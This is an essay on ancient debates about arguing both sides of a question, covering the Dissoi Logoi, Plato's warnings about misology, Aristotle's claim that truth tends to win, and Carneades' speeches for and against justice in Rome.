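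Wolfsdorf thinks it is the first speaker who drops the qualifier. If the identity thesis meant only that a thing can be good for one person and bad for another, he argues, nobody would need to oppose it, and the questions about parents and relatives would be irrelevant. So he takes the first speaker to infer also that illness is good because it is good for doctors, and bad because it is bad for the sick, and is therefore both. On this reading, the first speaker holds that nothing is purely good or purely bad, and the second speaker is right to attack him. Wolfsdorf grants that the inference is poor.

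The opening of the chapter counts somewhat against this reading, because the author includes the qualifiers when he first states the identity thesis. But even if Wolfsdorf is right, the second speech fails. If you cure your father of an illness, this is good for him and, by the first speaker's way of counting, bad for the doctors who would have treated him. Without the qualifiers, the cure is both good and bad, so you have done something for your father that is bad. That sounds terrible, but it means only that the cure is bad for somebody. The questioner can conclude that you harmed your father only by adding "for him" to "bad", which nothing in the first speech allows.

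Both theses could be false on Wolfsdorf's reading, which is another reason not to treat the chapter as a contest that one side must win. Wolfsdorf takes "the good" in these sentences to mean all the things that are good. The identity thesis then says that the good things and the bad things are exactly the same things, and the difference thesis says that nothing is both good and bad. Both are false if some things are good and bad, others only good, and others only bad. The examples about doctors and cobblers show at most that some things are both good and bad.

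The author answers this kind of argument in chapter 5, though he does not apply the answer to good and bad. The chapter starts with several arguments in the same style. A talent is heavier than a mina (both are weights) and lighter than two talents, so the same thing is both heavier and lighter. What exists here does not exist in Libya, so the same things exist and do not exist. In reply to the claim that the same man both exists and does not exist, the author asks, "Does he exist in some particular respect or in every respect?" Someone who says that the man does not exist because he is not in Libya has mistaken a denial about one place for a denial about every place.

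We can also ask of chapter 1 whether illness is good or bad in every respect. It is neither, because it is bad for the sick but good for the income of doctors. A reader who found the two speeches equally convincing, and so suspended judgment about whether good and bad are the same, would have stopped too early. Stating the claims more carefully shows what is right in each and leaves nothing to be undecided about.

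The puzzle in chapter 4, on truth and falsehood, can be resolved in the same way. If several people sitting in a row each say "I am an initiate" (someone admitted to a secret religious rite), they all say the same thing, but only the one who is an initiate speaks truly. So, according to the first speech, the same statement is true and false. The second speech has an objection rather like the one Plato's Socrates raises against Protagoras. Anyone who says that this claim is itself true must admit, by his own account, that it is false as well. A simpler reply is that the people in the row use the same words, but each makes a claim about a different person.

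Chapter 3 is harder to deal with in this way. Asking "in what respect?" gets rid of the claim that just and unjust are the same, but the captured man still doesn't know what to do. Even if we fully specify the man, the oath, the enemy and the city, two people may still disagree about whether he should keep his word. One might say that he owes more to his friends than to his captors, and the other that an oath sworn by the gods binds a man whatever the consequences. Like the two fathers in Antiphon, they agree about the facts and disagree about how to judge a single act.

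### What the work was for

The philosopher Myles Burnyeat advised readers to suspend judgment on every question about the *Dissoi Logoi*. That is reasonable advice about its purpose, though some proposed explanations of that purpose fit the text better than others.

Robinson thought the chapters were a teacher's lecture notes. The author often ends an argument with a phrase like "and likewise for all the other cases", which a lecturer could expand when speaking. Later Robinson thought it equally possible that the work was a manual of arguments that users altered as they passed it on, which would help explain its mixture of dialects. It would also explain how the author can agree with both sides, since "I" would be whoever was delivering the speech. Molinelli replies that the arguments are complete as they stand, and that the author boasts at the end of chapter 6 of having given a beginning,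 an end and a middle. Gagarin and Woodruff suggest that the author may have been a student of one of the Sophists or of Socrates.

Other scholars have looked for a doctrine in the work. The first speeches sound like Protagoras, who remarks in Plato's *Protagoras* that olive oil is good for the outside of the body and very bad for the inside, and Wolfsdorf thinks that followers of Protagoras were among those who held the identity theses. Robinson found the arguments for the identity theses generally better. But a relativist had no reason to write the second speeches, say in one of them that he agreed with it, and leave them all unanswered. Several scholars think instead that the author believed the difference theses, partly because those come last. That is weak evidence, because the work always puts them last.

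Wolfsdorf himself proposes that the puzzles are an advertisement for an art that the author believed he could teach. In chapter 8 the author describes this as a single art whose possessor can converse by brief question and answer, plead in court, speak in public, and teach the nature of everything. The author says that such a man knows what is just and therefore also knows its contrary. Wolfsdorf argues that the early chapters are meant to make the audience lose confidence in its grasp of good and bad, so that it will want the art that clears up the confusion. He compares Plato's *Euthydemus*, where Socrates tells a bewildered boy that the two sophists confusing him are only performing the first part of an initiation.

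This reading explains the order of the chapters better than the alternatives, and Molinelli independently reads chapter 8 as a manifesto and the earlier chapters as samples. It is still an inference, because the author never says in chapter 8 that his art will solve the puzzles of chapter 1. His argument for the art is also unimpressive. He claims that the expert knows everything, because the expert knows all the skills of argument and arguments are about everything that exists. But someone can know how to argue about medicine without knowing any medicine.

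The author did not think that the two sides of every question must be equally strong. Chapter 6 opens with a view that he calls "neither true nor new", that wisdom and moral excellence cannot be taught. He lists five proofs of it and answers each. One proof is that a person who hands something over no longer has it, and he replies that teachers of reading still know their letters. Another is that there are no recognized teachers of excellence, and he asks what the sophists teach, if not that. A third is that many people have become eminent without studying under sophists. He replies that a naturally gifted person can grasp most of the subject after learning a little from the people who taught him to talk. He adds that we do learn our words, even though we do not know who taught us, since a Greek baby sent to Persia at birth would grow up speaking Persian. At the end he says he is not claiming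 that excellence can be taught, only that these proofs do not satisfy him. In modern terms, he mostly undercuts the proofs, which means that he removes the support they gave to the belief without giving evidence that the belief is false.

In chapter 7 he drops the second speaker almost entirely. He opposes the public speakers who want cities to fill their offices by lot, as Athens did for most of its magistrates. He argues that nobody assigns jobs to household slaves by lot, which could leave the cook driving the oxen and the ox-driver cooking, and that nobody would pick archers and cavalrymen that way in a war. The only opposing claim he reports is that the lot is very democratic. He answers that it is the least democratic method, since every city contains men who hate the people, and sooner or later the lot will fall to one of them.

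## Plato and Aristotle on whether truth wins in argument

The *Dissoi Logoi* argues that good and bad are the same, then that they are different. Plato thought that arguing this way harmed many of the people who spent their time on it. He believed they stopped trusting arguments of any kind and, if they were young, also stopped caring about right and wrong. Aristotle, who studied with Plato for about twenty years, recommended learning to argue both sides, and thought that the truth has a natural advantage when people do.

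### Hatred of argument

Plato's *Phaedo* (1914 translation) describes Socrates' last day, which he spends in prison trying to prove to his friends that the soul is immortal. He has convinced most of them when Simmias and Cebes object. Simmias suggests that the soul may be a harmony of the body's parts and so would perish with them. Cebes suggests that a soul might wear out many bodies, as a man wears out many cloaks, and still die before the last one does.

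These objections upset the other listeners, both because of what they imply about the soul and because, as Lima (2018) explains in *The Consequences of Misology*, the listeners begin to doubt argument itself. They had been firmly persuaded, but now they distrust even arguments nobody has made yet. They wonder whether they are worthless judges or whether the subject itself allows no certainty.

Socrates interrupts the discussion to warn his listeners against misology, the hatred of argument, which he compares to the hatred of people. A man who knows little about people trusts someone completely and then finds him dishonest. After this happens several more times, even with his closest friends, he hates everybody. If he had understood people better, he would have expected very few to be thoroughly good or thoroughly bad.

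In the same way, someone with no skill in argument is sure that an argument is true and later decides that it is false, "whether it really is so or not". After this happens many times, he concludes that no argument is sound. Socrates thinks this happens especially to people who spend their time on *antilogikoi logoi*, opposed arguments. They come to think they are the wisest of men because they alone have noticed that everything goes up and down like the tide in the Euripus, a strait where the current keeps changing direction. Ebrey (2023), in *Misology and the Soul as a harmonia*, considers misology a particular danger for aspiring philosophers such as Socrates' companions. That seems right, since a person must expect a lot from arguments to be badly disappointed by them.

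Ülgen (2025), in *Countering the Formidable Accuser*, reads this passage as Plato's answer to Aristophanes and finds an early case of misology in *Clouds*. Strepsiades fits the description well because he puts complete faith in the Worse Argument, hears his son use the new learning to justify beating him, and then sets fire to Socrates' school.

Socrates advises his friends to blame their own lack of skill rather than the arguments. They should assume that "we ourselves are not yet in sound condition" and work to improve. But he doesn't prove that any sound argument about the soul exists. He says only that if one exists and can be learned, it would be sad for a man to miss it out of annoyance. The listeners' experience doesn't show whether one exists either, because they would have kept changing their minds whether they were poor judges or there was no sound argument to find.

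The advice is still worth trying. Someone who blames his own lack of skill, rather than argument itself, has a reason to practise and see whether his opinions settle down, as they do for people who study geometry. The advice is less convincing if practice doesn't help. Skilled philosophers still disagree about the soul, and few of them now accept the proof with which Socrates ends the discussion. If a practised person keeps changing his mind about one subject, he has some reason to suspect that the subject is the problem, but not to give up on argument in general.

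Socrates also drops part of his comparison between arguments and people too quickly. He says that, unlike people, arguments are not mostly middling, which Lima takes to mean that an argument is simply true or false. This fits proofs, but much ordinary argument supports a conclusion without settling it. In Aristotle's example, the strong man who says he would have feared suspicion gives a weak reason, but still a reason. Readers who expect every argument to be either decisive or worthless will be disappointed repeatedly, and could avoid this by knowing that most arguments are neither.

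Jacquette, in *Socrates on the Moral Mischief of Misology* (2014), finds Socrates' moral objections to misology inconclusive and offers a logical one. We would need a strong reason to dismiss argument as a way of reaching the truth, and giving that reason would mean relying on argument. This is a good reply to someone who tries to prove that all argument is useless. It doesn't help a person who has simply lost heart, which is what Jacquette thinks Socrates had in mind. It also doesn't refute the narrower view that arguments about subjects like justice have a poor record, since a person can hold that view while trusting other reasoning.

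### Teaching refutation to the young

Plato returns to the danger in the *Republic* (1930 translation), where Socrates is planning the education of a city's future rulers. Socrates imagines a boy who grows up in a rich family among flatterers. While the boy believes the couple raising him are his parents, he honours them more than the flatterers. As a young man he learns that they are not his parents, and he can't find his real ones. Unless he has an unusually good character, he then stops caring about the couple who raised him and lives as the flatterers suggest.

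The parents in this story stand for the convictions about justice and honour that people grow up with, and the flatterers for pleasures that tempt them to act against those convictions. Someone asks the young man what the honourable is, and he gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver. An argument refutes it. After this happens many times and in many ways, he comes to believe that the thing he called honourable is "no more honourable than it is base". The same happens with the just and the good. He no longer respects the old principles and has not found true ones, so he does what he likes.

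Boys who have just discovered refutation make matters worse, because they treat it as a game and tear at everyone who comes near, like puppies. After they have refuted many people and lost to many, they quickly stop believing anything they believed before, and other people come to despise philosophy because of them. Socrates would therefore keep the young away from argument. He would admit only people of steady character, at about thirty, train them for five years, and then send them to hold military commands and other offices for fifteen years.

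The young man in this passage makes a mistake in reasoning. Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates considers the idea that justice is telling the truth and returning what you have borrowed. He asks about a friend who lent you weapons and has since gone mad. You shouldn't give them back, so the definition fails, but it is still usually just to return what you borrow. Anyone who concluded that returning things is no more just than keeping them would repeat the error about justified lies in the *Dissoi Logoi*. The refutations undercut the young man's convictions, which had rested on the lawgiver's authority, but they don't show that those convictions are false, just as learning about his birth doesn't show the adopted son that his parents treated him badly.

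Plato could accept all this, since he is predicting what young people will do, not defending it. Socrates even calls their behaviour pardonable. But the prediction rests on what Socrates says everyone has noticed, and he names no one as an example. Plato may have become somewhat less pessimistic later. His translator Paul Shorey points out that the *Sophist*, a later dialogue, presents refutation for the young more favourably. A speaker there compares it to the purge a patient needs before food will do any good.

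### Why Aristotle wanted speakers to argue opposites

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that an orator should be able to prove opposite conclusions. He adds that nobody should persuade people of both, because it is wrong to persuade them to do wrong. The ability is useful because a speaker who has worked out both cases is less likely to miss how things really stand, and can answer an opponent who argues unfairly.

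Aristotle acknowledges that a person could do great harm with skill in argument, but replies that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and generalship, and of every good thing except virtue. This answers people who feared what a trained speaker might do to others. It is a weaker answer to the *Republic*, where Plato fears what the training does to the student. Plato thought early practice in refutation gave students worse aims along with more skill, whereas exercise doesn't usually worsen people's aims as it strengthens them.

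Aristotle makes a more ambitious claim for the practice in *Topics*, his handbook on dialectic, a form of debate in which one person defends a thesis and another questions him. He lists three uses for the skill: mental training, conversation that starts from other people's own opinions, and philosophy. He says it helps in philosophy because someone who can raise difficulties on both sides of a subject will more easily see what is true and false in it. He doesn't explain how, but the speeches about illness in the *Dissoi Logoi* are an example, since comparing them reveals the missing qualifier.

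Dialectic is also useful for examining the first principles of a science. Nobody can prove these from within the science, because everything else in it depends on them, so we have to start from opinions that everyone, or most people, or the wise accept. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Aristotle's rhetoric, dialectic as Aristotle understood it tests claims and checks whether they are consistent, and doesn't establish that they are true.

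Plato and Aristotle are closer on this subject than they first appear. Plato's Socrates tells his friends to acquire skill in argument, and Aristotle's *Topics* teaches it in eight books. They differ mainly over whether practicing argument will ruin some of the people who try it.

### What the truth needs in order to win

Aristotle was also optimistic about audiences, though a student may learn from arguing both sides even if audiences usually believe the wrong one. He says in the *Rhetoric* that the true and the just are by nature *kreitto* ("stronger") than their opposites. The same Greek word appears in the promise of Protagoras, which Aristotle attacks later in the work. He adds that what is true and better is, "generally speaking", always easier to prove and more likely to persuade. If a court decides wrongly, he blames the advocates on the losing side.

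In *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy*, Thorp (2012) describes Aristotle's claim that the truth tends to win as the great answer to Plato, and complains that commentators have mostly ignored it. Plato wanted speakers to know the truth before they tried to persuade anyone. But if the truth tends to win, people who don't know it could find it by debating. Whether this works depends on the speakers, the listeners and the subject.

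For truth to win, the side that has it needs a competent speaker, and both sides need to keep to the point. Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks taught slander and how to arouse pity, which distract jurors from the case. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that rhetoric for Aristotle is skill in giving listeners good grounds for conviction. On that reading, Aristotle's optimism about truth is easier to share, because there are probably more good grounds for what is true than for what is false. But his optimism then applies only to speakers who practise rhetoric as he thought they should, and Athenian litigants could also appeal to pity by bringing their weeping children into court.

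For truth to win, listeners need to recognize the better argument. Aristotle thought that people have enough natural capacity for the truth and reach it in most cases. In the opening chapter of the *Topics*, he says that the fallacy in merely contentious arguments is usually obvious even to people of little understanding. But he also wrote a whole treatise, *On Sophistical Refutations*, to explain such fallacies, which suggests that many people missed them. The *Rhetoric* also mentions audiences that even a speaker with exact knowledge could not instruct, and jurors who give in to one of the litigants without really judging. Plato was more pessimistic. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that if he is ever put on trial, he will be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children.

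The subject of a debate affects whether truth wins, because a speaker has to start from what his audience already accepts. This helps whichever side common opinion favors, even when that side is wrong. Aristotle argued that the earth stands still, partly because a stone thrown straight up comes down where it started. This was a good argument from common experience, and for many centuries the people who were right about the earth had the harder case to make. They won after astronomers and physicists found evidence that was unavailable in Aristotle's day. Truth may gain most of its advantage through generations of inquiry and have much less of it in a single debate.

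Aristotle accepted that argument cannot settle every question. A chapter of the *Topics* lists questions with plausible arguments on both sides, and others so large that we have no argument about them. In the *Rhetoric* he grants that some matters leave room only for divided opinion.

### On average and in each case

Aristotle can't have meant that the true side wins every contest, since he discusses wrong verdicts. He says that it has an advantage by nature, which presumably means an advantage when the speakers are equally good. Even this doesn't imply that the truth wins most of the contests people actually hold. Suppose that the true side wins seven trials in ten when the speakers are evenly matched, and four in ten when the false side has the better speaker. If litigants with bad cases know that they need help, and manage to hire the better speaker in eight trials out of ten, with the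 speakers evenly matched in the other two, the true side will win

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

of the time, or slightly less than half. The truth would have a natural advantage and still lose more often than it won.

Even if every trial had evenly matched speakers, three verdicts in ten would be wrong, and a juror might not be able to tell from the winning speech whether his own verdict was one of them. Thorp ends by separating two claims that Aristotle may have treated as one. The first is that a debate will discover the likely truth, meaning what seems true after both sides have spoken. The second is that a debate will likely discover the truth. Thorp defends the first on the ground that in ethics and politics we have no separate access to what is true, so we have to go by what seems true. But a practised speaker can change what seems true. To get from the first claim to the second, Aristotle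 needs a reason to think that the case that seems better is usually right, and for this he relies on his confidence in people's natural capacity for the truth.

Aristotle's remark about advocates also makes the claim hard to refute, because any victory for the false side can be blamed on the other speaker's poor performance. A fair test would need to measure skill separately from the verdict. Experimenters could choose questions whose answers they know but the audience doesn't, randomly assign the sides to speakers of similar ability, and count how often the true side wins, much as some modern debate experiments do. If the true side won no more than half the time over many questions, Aristotle would be wrong about those subjects and those listeners.

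There is no agreed list of answers for checking verdicts about what is just. Most modern readers think the Athenians were right to change their minds about Mytilene, and might count the second vote as a win for the truth. They would then have to count the first vote as a loss, and they would be judging both votes by their own moral judgment, which is also partly a product of the arguments they have heard.

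## Carneades' speeches for and against justice

Plato wanted to keep young people away from refutation, but about seventy-five years after his death it became the main activity of his own school. Arcesilaus, who took over the Academy around 272 BCE, stopped developing Plato's doctrines and examined other people's instead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, anyone who wanted to hear him had to state an opinion first. Arcesilaus then argued against it, and the visitor defended it as well as he could. Arguing both sides therefore usually took two people, but Carneades of Cyrene, who led the Academy about a century later, sometimes argued both himself. His most famous performance was a pair of speeches in Rome, the first in praise of justice and the second against it.

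### Arguing from the opponent's premises

An Academic tried to argue from premises that his opponent already accepted or would find hard to reject. This let him show that the opponent's views led to trouble without taking a position himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) explains.

The usual opponents were the Stoics, a rival school in Athens whose founder was Zeno. In their vocabulary, an impression is the way something looks or seems to a person, and to assent is to accept that things are as they seem. They held that a perfectly wise person never has a mere opinion, because he assents only to impressions so clear that no false one could be like them. The Academics replied roughly as follows:

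1. The Stoic wise person assents only to impressions of a kind that could not be false.
2. For any true impression, there could be a false one that seems exactly the same. People confuse twins, or two eggs, and dreams seem real while they last.
3. So no impression is of the kind the Stoics require.
4. So the Stoic wise person assents to nothing.

The Stoics rejected the second premise, partly by denying that two things could ever be exactly alike. This avoided the contradiction but weakened their claim that their philosophy agreed with what everybody already thinks. The Academics did not have to believe the conclusion themselves. Neither Arcesilaus nor Carneades left any philosophical writings, and even their successors disagreed about how much of what they argued the two men believed.

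Most of what we know about the method comes from Cicero, the Roman statesman and orator, who had studied with Philo of Larissa, probably the last head of the Academy. In *Academica*, Cicero (1933) says that he and his fellow Academics argue on both sides only to arrive at something true, or as close to the truth as possible. Elsewhere in the work, he says that Arcesilaus had a different purpose and argued against everyone's opinions so that, when people found equally weighty reasons on opposite sides, they would more easily withhold assent from both.

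A single discussion can hardly achieve both purposes, because if the reasons come out equal, nobody has learned which side is nearer the truth. The purposes fit together better over a lifetime, since a person who has not made up his mind is still free to look. Cicero thought that most people lose this freedom early. They join a school when they are too young to judge it, perhaps after hearing one lecture, and then cling to its doctrines like sailors thrown onto a rock by a storm. Cicero rejects the defense that they are trusting a wise teacher, because he thinks only a wise person can recognize one.

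### The embassy of 155 BCE

In 155 BCE Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to ask the senate to lift a fine the city incurred for its actions against the town of Oropus. Carneades went with Diogenes of Babylon, a Stoic, and Critolaus, the head of Aristotle's school. None of them had taken part in politics, and Mas (2020), in *La embajada del 155 a. C.*, supposes that the Athenians chose them for their skill at arguing. The senate greatly reduced the fine, and Kotarcic (2024), in *Cicero Carneadeus*, adds that Athens never paid even the smaller sum.

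The story of the speeches comes mainly from Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century CE. He says that Carneades spoke at length in favour of justice before Galba and Cato the Censor, the greatest orators of the time, and refuted his own arguments the next day.

Neither speech survives. Instead, we have a speech that Cicero wrote about a century later for *On the Republic*, a dialogue among Roman statesmen of Carneades' time and the generation after. A former consul named Philus argues against justice on Carneades' behalf, and his friend Laelius answers him. Most of the text comes from a palimpsest, a manuscript whose parchment was reused for another work, which scholars discovered in 1819 with many pages missing. Lactantius fills some of the gaps by quoting and summarizing parts of Philus' speech to refute them, but Hahm (1999), in *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus*,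 calculates that well under half of the speech survives.

In *On the Republic* (Cicero, 1928), Philus takes the part reluctantly and complains that his friends want him to defend wickedness. Laelius tells him not to worry, because everyone knows that Philus is honest and that he likes to argue the other side because he thinks it the easiest way to reach the truth. Philus replies that people who look for gold don't mind getting muddy, and that justice is worth more than gold.

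### The case against justice

Philus begins by arguing that justice is a product of government, not nature. If it were natural, he says, just and unjust would be the same for everyone, like hot and cold or bitter and sweet. But he says a traveller would find that peoples disagree about what is right. Egyptians worship a bull. Greeks and Romans build splendid temples, while the Persian king Xerxes burned the temples of Athens because he thought it wicked to shut gods inside walls. Cretans and Aetolians consider piracy honourable. Gauls think it disgraceful to grow their own grain, so they take up arms and harvest other people's fields.

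The comparison with hot and cold is odd, since Protagoras had used the wind to argue that such things are not the same for everyone. People also disagree about plenty of natural facts. Greeks once disagreed about the shape of the earth, but that didn't mean it had no shape. The variety of customs is still some evidence for Philus, because we would expect more agreement if nature taught justice clearly to everyone. But several of his examples involve people who approved of robbing foreigners. They may have agreed with everyone else about what justice requires but not about whether they owed it to outsiders.

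Some of Philus' Roman examples support his opponents' view of justice more than his own. Rome forbade the peoples beyond the Alps to plant olives and vines, so that Roman groves and vineyards would be worth more. Philus says that people call this prudent but not just. He also says that the Voconian law of about 169 BCE, which limited what women could inherit, is "full of injustice to women". It would let Publius Crassus' only child have a hundred million sesterces, but not let Philus' own daughter have three million. If justice were only what a government lays down, a properly passed law could not be unjust. Philus can answer that he is borrowing his standard of justice from his opponents, as an Academic would, but then the examples work only against people who accept that standard.

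Philus next asks which laws a just man should obey, since laws conflict and change and he can't obey them all. His opponents might say that a good man follows what is truly just, whatever the local law, and gives everyone his due. Philus then asks what is due to animals. Pythagoras and Empedocles, both serious thinkers, taught that justice covers every living creature, while the Stoics, as Mas points out, limited it to gods and human beings. The text breaks off here. All sides can accept the rule "give everyone his due" because it doesn't settle who is due anything, or how much.

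The second part of the case is that justice, if it exists, is foolish. In Lactantius' summary, nature leads all living creatures to seek their own advantage, so a man who gives up his own for somebody else's harms himself. The same is true of nations. If the Romans wanted to be just, they would have to return everything they had taken and go back to living in huts. In Cicero, Philus cites the monuments of Rome's greatest generals, which praise them for extending the boundaries of the empire, something they could do only by taking other people's land. Philus apparently also told the story of a pirate who was asked what wickedness drove him to trouble the sea with his one ship. The pirate answered that it was the same wickedness that drove his questioner, Alexander the Great, to trouble the whole world.

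Philus argues that people praise justice because they are weak. The best outcome, he says, is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to be forever doing wrong and suffering it. Since nobody is sure of being strong enough to get the best outcome, people agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. The argument comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates' friend Glaucon argues against justice hoping that Socrates will refute him.

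Philus also takes from Glaucon the case of two men with the wrong reputations. One is a model of justice, but his whole nation believes he is a criminal. His fellow citizens arrest him, blind him, brand him and drive him out to live as a beggar. The other is thoroughly wicked, but everyone thinks he is the best man in the world and gives him wealth, offices and military commands. Philus asks who would be mad enough to hesitate over which man to be. He says nations would choose the same way, since none would rather be a just slave than an unjust master.

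Philus gives an example from his own time as consul. Two Roman commanders, Pompeius and Mancinus, had each made a treaty with the Spanish town of Numantia that Rome then refused to honour. Mancinus supported a bill to hand him over to the Numantines as compensation, while Pompeius fought a similar bill against him. Philus says Mancinus was the more honourable and Pompeius the more sensible.

The examples Lactantius preserves from near the end of the speech are about private life. A man is selling something that he knows has serious faults. If he tells the buyer, he is just but a fool, and if he keeps quiet, he is wise but unjust. After a shipwreck, a man in the water finds somebody weaker holding on to a plank that will support only one of them. If he is just, he will leave the plank alone and drown, and if he is wise, he will push the other man off, especially as nobody is there to see it.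 In a third example, a soldier fleeing a lost battle could save himself by taking a wounded man's horse. In another work, Cicero attributes to Carneades the case of a man who knows that a snake is hidden where someone is about to sit, and who would profit from that person's death. He would be wicked not to give a warning, but nobody could ever prove that he knew.

The followers of Epicurus taught that a wise man acts justly because wrongdoers live in fear of punishment. The secrecy in these examples weakens that reason, since a man alone at sea has much less to fear.

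The plank is the strongest argument in the speech. It does not depend on what the Gauls thought, and it challenges two beliefs that defenders of justice usually held together, that justice serves other people's advantage and that it never conflicts with wisdom. If wisdom never leads a man to harm himself, they have to say either that drowning does not harm him or that pushing the other man off is just. They could instead say that wisdom sometimes requires a man to accept harm, but then they can no longer promise that being just will make his life go better.

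The plank example is also hard to reconcile with the first part of the speech. If there is no justice apart from the laws of particular cities, it is not obvious why taking a plank in the open sea would be unjust. Listeners who feel that it would be rely on a standard that Philus has just said does not exist. Lactantius' summary avoids the difficulty by offering alternatives, that there is no justice or that justice is folly. But a listener who is strongly moved by the example has a reason to doubt the argument from customs.

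### How Laelius answers

In one fragment, Laelius says that young Romans should not listen to a certain man, probably Carneades. If the man believes what he says, "he is a villain", and if he does not, as Laelius prefers to think, his words still do harm. Laelius had encouraged Philus to make the speech, so he does not object to arguing the other side among experienced friends, but like Plato he objects to doing it in front of the young. His remark doesn't help decide whether justice is natural, since a speaker's character doesn't determine whether his argument is good.

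He answers the argument from the variety of customs with a famous statement of natural law, the idea that some rules bind everyone, whatever their government's laws. He says true law is "right reason in agreement with nature". It is the same in Rome and Athens, now and in the future. Neither the senate nor the people can release anyone from it, because God made it. Whoever disobeys it is running away from himself, and suffers the worst penalties even if he escapes what people usually call punishment.

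This is a coherent reply to Philus. If true law differs from local law, a thousand different codes might show only that most of them are wrong. But in the surviving text, Laelius doesn't explain how to find out what the true law requires, except to say that nobody needs to look outside himself for an interpreter of it. Pythagoras and the Stoics presumably both looked inside themselves, yet they came to different conclusions about animals. Philus had foreseen this kind of answer, and it leaves his question about what is due to whom unanswered.

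Laelius is less convincing about Rome. He says that a good state fights only to defend its honour or its safety, and that the Romans gained their empire by defending their allies. He also argues that nature gives power to the best for the benefit of the weak, as the mind rules the body. Conquerors have often made such claims, and Laelius assumes that Romans are suited to rule Spaniards as the mind rules the body, which a Spaniard would dispute. Laelius does see that Romans can be unjust. He criticizes the reformer Tiberius Gracchus for violating the treaty rights of Rome's allies, and fears that the state will not last if it starts to rule by force. Mas notes that this makes justice valuable for its results, which is close to the view that Laelius is trying to refute. A person can consistently value justice both for itself and for its results. But an appeal to results has no force when injustice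 is safe, and Philus deliberately chose examples in which it is.

Laelius also discusses the good man whom everyone thinks wicked. He grants that a good man wants honour and that virtue has no other reward. If ingratitude or envy deprives the man of honour, Laelius says, he still has many consolations and can rely on the excellence of virtue itself. Someone who already cares about being good might find this true. But Philus had asked why anyone should care about being good if everyone will think him wicked, and Laelius's reply would seem to him to assume the answer.

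No reply about the plank survives, perhaps because only scattered fragments of Laelius' speech remain. Cicero returned to several such cases in *On Duties*, which he wrote in 44 BCE. There he reports that Diogenes of Babylon, Carneades' companion on the embassy, thought a seller had to reveal only the faults that the law required him to. Diogenes' pupil Antipater thought the seller should reveal everything, and Cicero sides with Antipater. Cicero also reports a Stoic's view that if two wise men have one plank, the man whose life matters less should give it up, and that they should draw lots if their lives matter equally. This is a sensible account of what would be fair, but it doesn't answer Philus' question of why the stronger swimmer should let go if he loses the draw.

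Mas concludes that Philus defends the bad case well and Laelius defends the good one badly. This seems right about the text we have, though Philus' best arguments show that people can suffer for being just and do much less to show that justice is unreal. Laelius has a reasonable answer to the argument about customs, but only a hopeful one to the argument about suffering.

### What Carneades meant to show

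Lactantius gives two accounts of Carneades' purpose. In one, Carneades was showing off his skill and did not speak with the seriousness people expect of a philosopher. In the other, he wanted to show that the defenders of justice had no firm arguments for it, which would undercut only their belief. He did not think justice itself deserved blame.

The second account fits the Academy's practice better. Carneades argued similarly about the gods, and according to Cicero he did so to show that the Stoics had explained nothing about them, not to deny that they existed. The second account would also explain the order of the speeches in Rome. The speech for justice would have presented the best arguments available, apparently those of Plato and Aristotle, and the next day's speech would have rebutted them. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century CE, insists that Carneades was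 not unjust.

Lactantius had his own reasons for favoring the interpretation that Carneades refuted Plato without refuting justice itself. He thought that pagan philosophers could not defend justice because they did not know its source, and that Christians could do so easily. Carneades' speech helped him argue this. His motive doesn't make the report false, but it does make him a less reliable source for what Carneades intended.

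The arguments in Philus' speech also do more than undercut the case for justice. If the customs of different peoples are evidence of anything, they are evidence that justice is not natural. Perhaps Carneades thought this evidence would balance the evidence on the other side and leave his listeners unable to assent to either side.

### Cato's alarm

Plutarch, in his life of Cato, says that Carneades captivated the young Romans who loved learning. Their elders were pleased to see them taking up Greek culture, but Cato was not. He feared that the young men would value a reputation for speaking more than one for deeds and military service. So he urged the senate to decide quickly on the fine and let the philosophers go back to their schools and debate with the sons of the Greeks, while young Romans listened to their own laws and magistrates as before.

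Plutarch does not mention justice or two opposed speeches. He says that Cato had nothing against Carneades personally but disliked philosophy in general, and even called Socrates a chatterer who had tried to undermine his city's customs. But Plutarch also attributes to Cato one complaint about the speakers themselves, that they could easily persuade people of anything they liked.

Pliny the Elder writes in his *Natural History* that Cato, after hearing Carneades, advised the senate to send the envoys away as soon as possible, solely because it was hard to tell where the truth was when Carneades was arguing. This is a better reason than the one Plutarch gives Cato. If a speaker can make any conclusion convincing, then finding his conclusion convincing tells the listener almost nothing about whether it is true. Cato's remedy is weaker, because sending Carneades home would stop Romans from hearing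 his arguments without giving them any better reasons for what they already believed.

### Whether it happened

The embassy certainly took place, but scholars have doubted almost everything else in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the historian C. Drecoll and the Latinist J. G. F. Powell for these doubts, which include whether Carneades gave the lectures at all.

All the evidence for the two speeches is late. Mas counts only three ancient authors who say that Carneades argued for and against justice in Rome. The earliest is Cicero, who says it through a character in his dialogue *On the Republic*. The others are Quintilian and Lactantius, and Lactantius was using Cicero. Some sources describe the ambassadors' public displays of eloquence and others mention speeches on justice, but Powell noticed that none says the public speeches were about justice. According to Kotarcic,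 only Pliny and Plutarch report Cato's reaction, and both wrote more than two centuries after the event. Cicero himself seems not to have looked into the occasion, since in March 45 BCE, about six years after writing *On the Republic*, he asked his friend Atticus what business had brought the philosophers to Rome.

It is also hard to see how the second speech could have helped Carneades win the favour he had come to ask of the senate, since it meant telling the Romans that to be just they would have to go back to their huts. The French scholar Jean-Louis Ferrary suggested that Cicero may have added the criticism of the empire himself.

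Cicero found a better-attested story in a book by Clitomachus, who was in a position to know because he had been Carneades' student and companion for many years. While the philosophers were waiting for the senate, the praetor Aulus Albinus, a senior magistrate, joked that in Carneades' opinion he must not be a real praetor, nor Rome a real city. Carneades pointed to Diogenes and replied that this was the opinion of the Stoic here. (The Stoics taught that only a wise man truly holds any office.) The story doesn't mention speeches on justice, but it is a small example of the Academic method, since Carneades attributes an absurd conclusion to the people whose premises lead to it.

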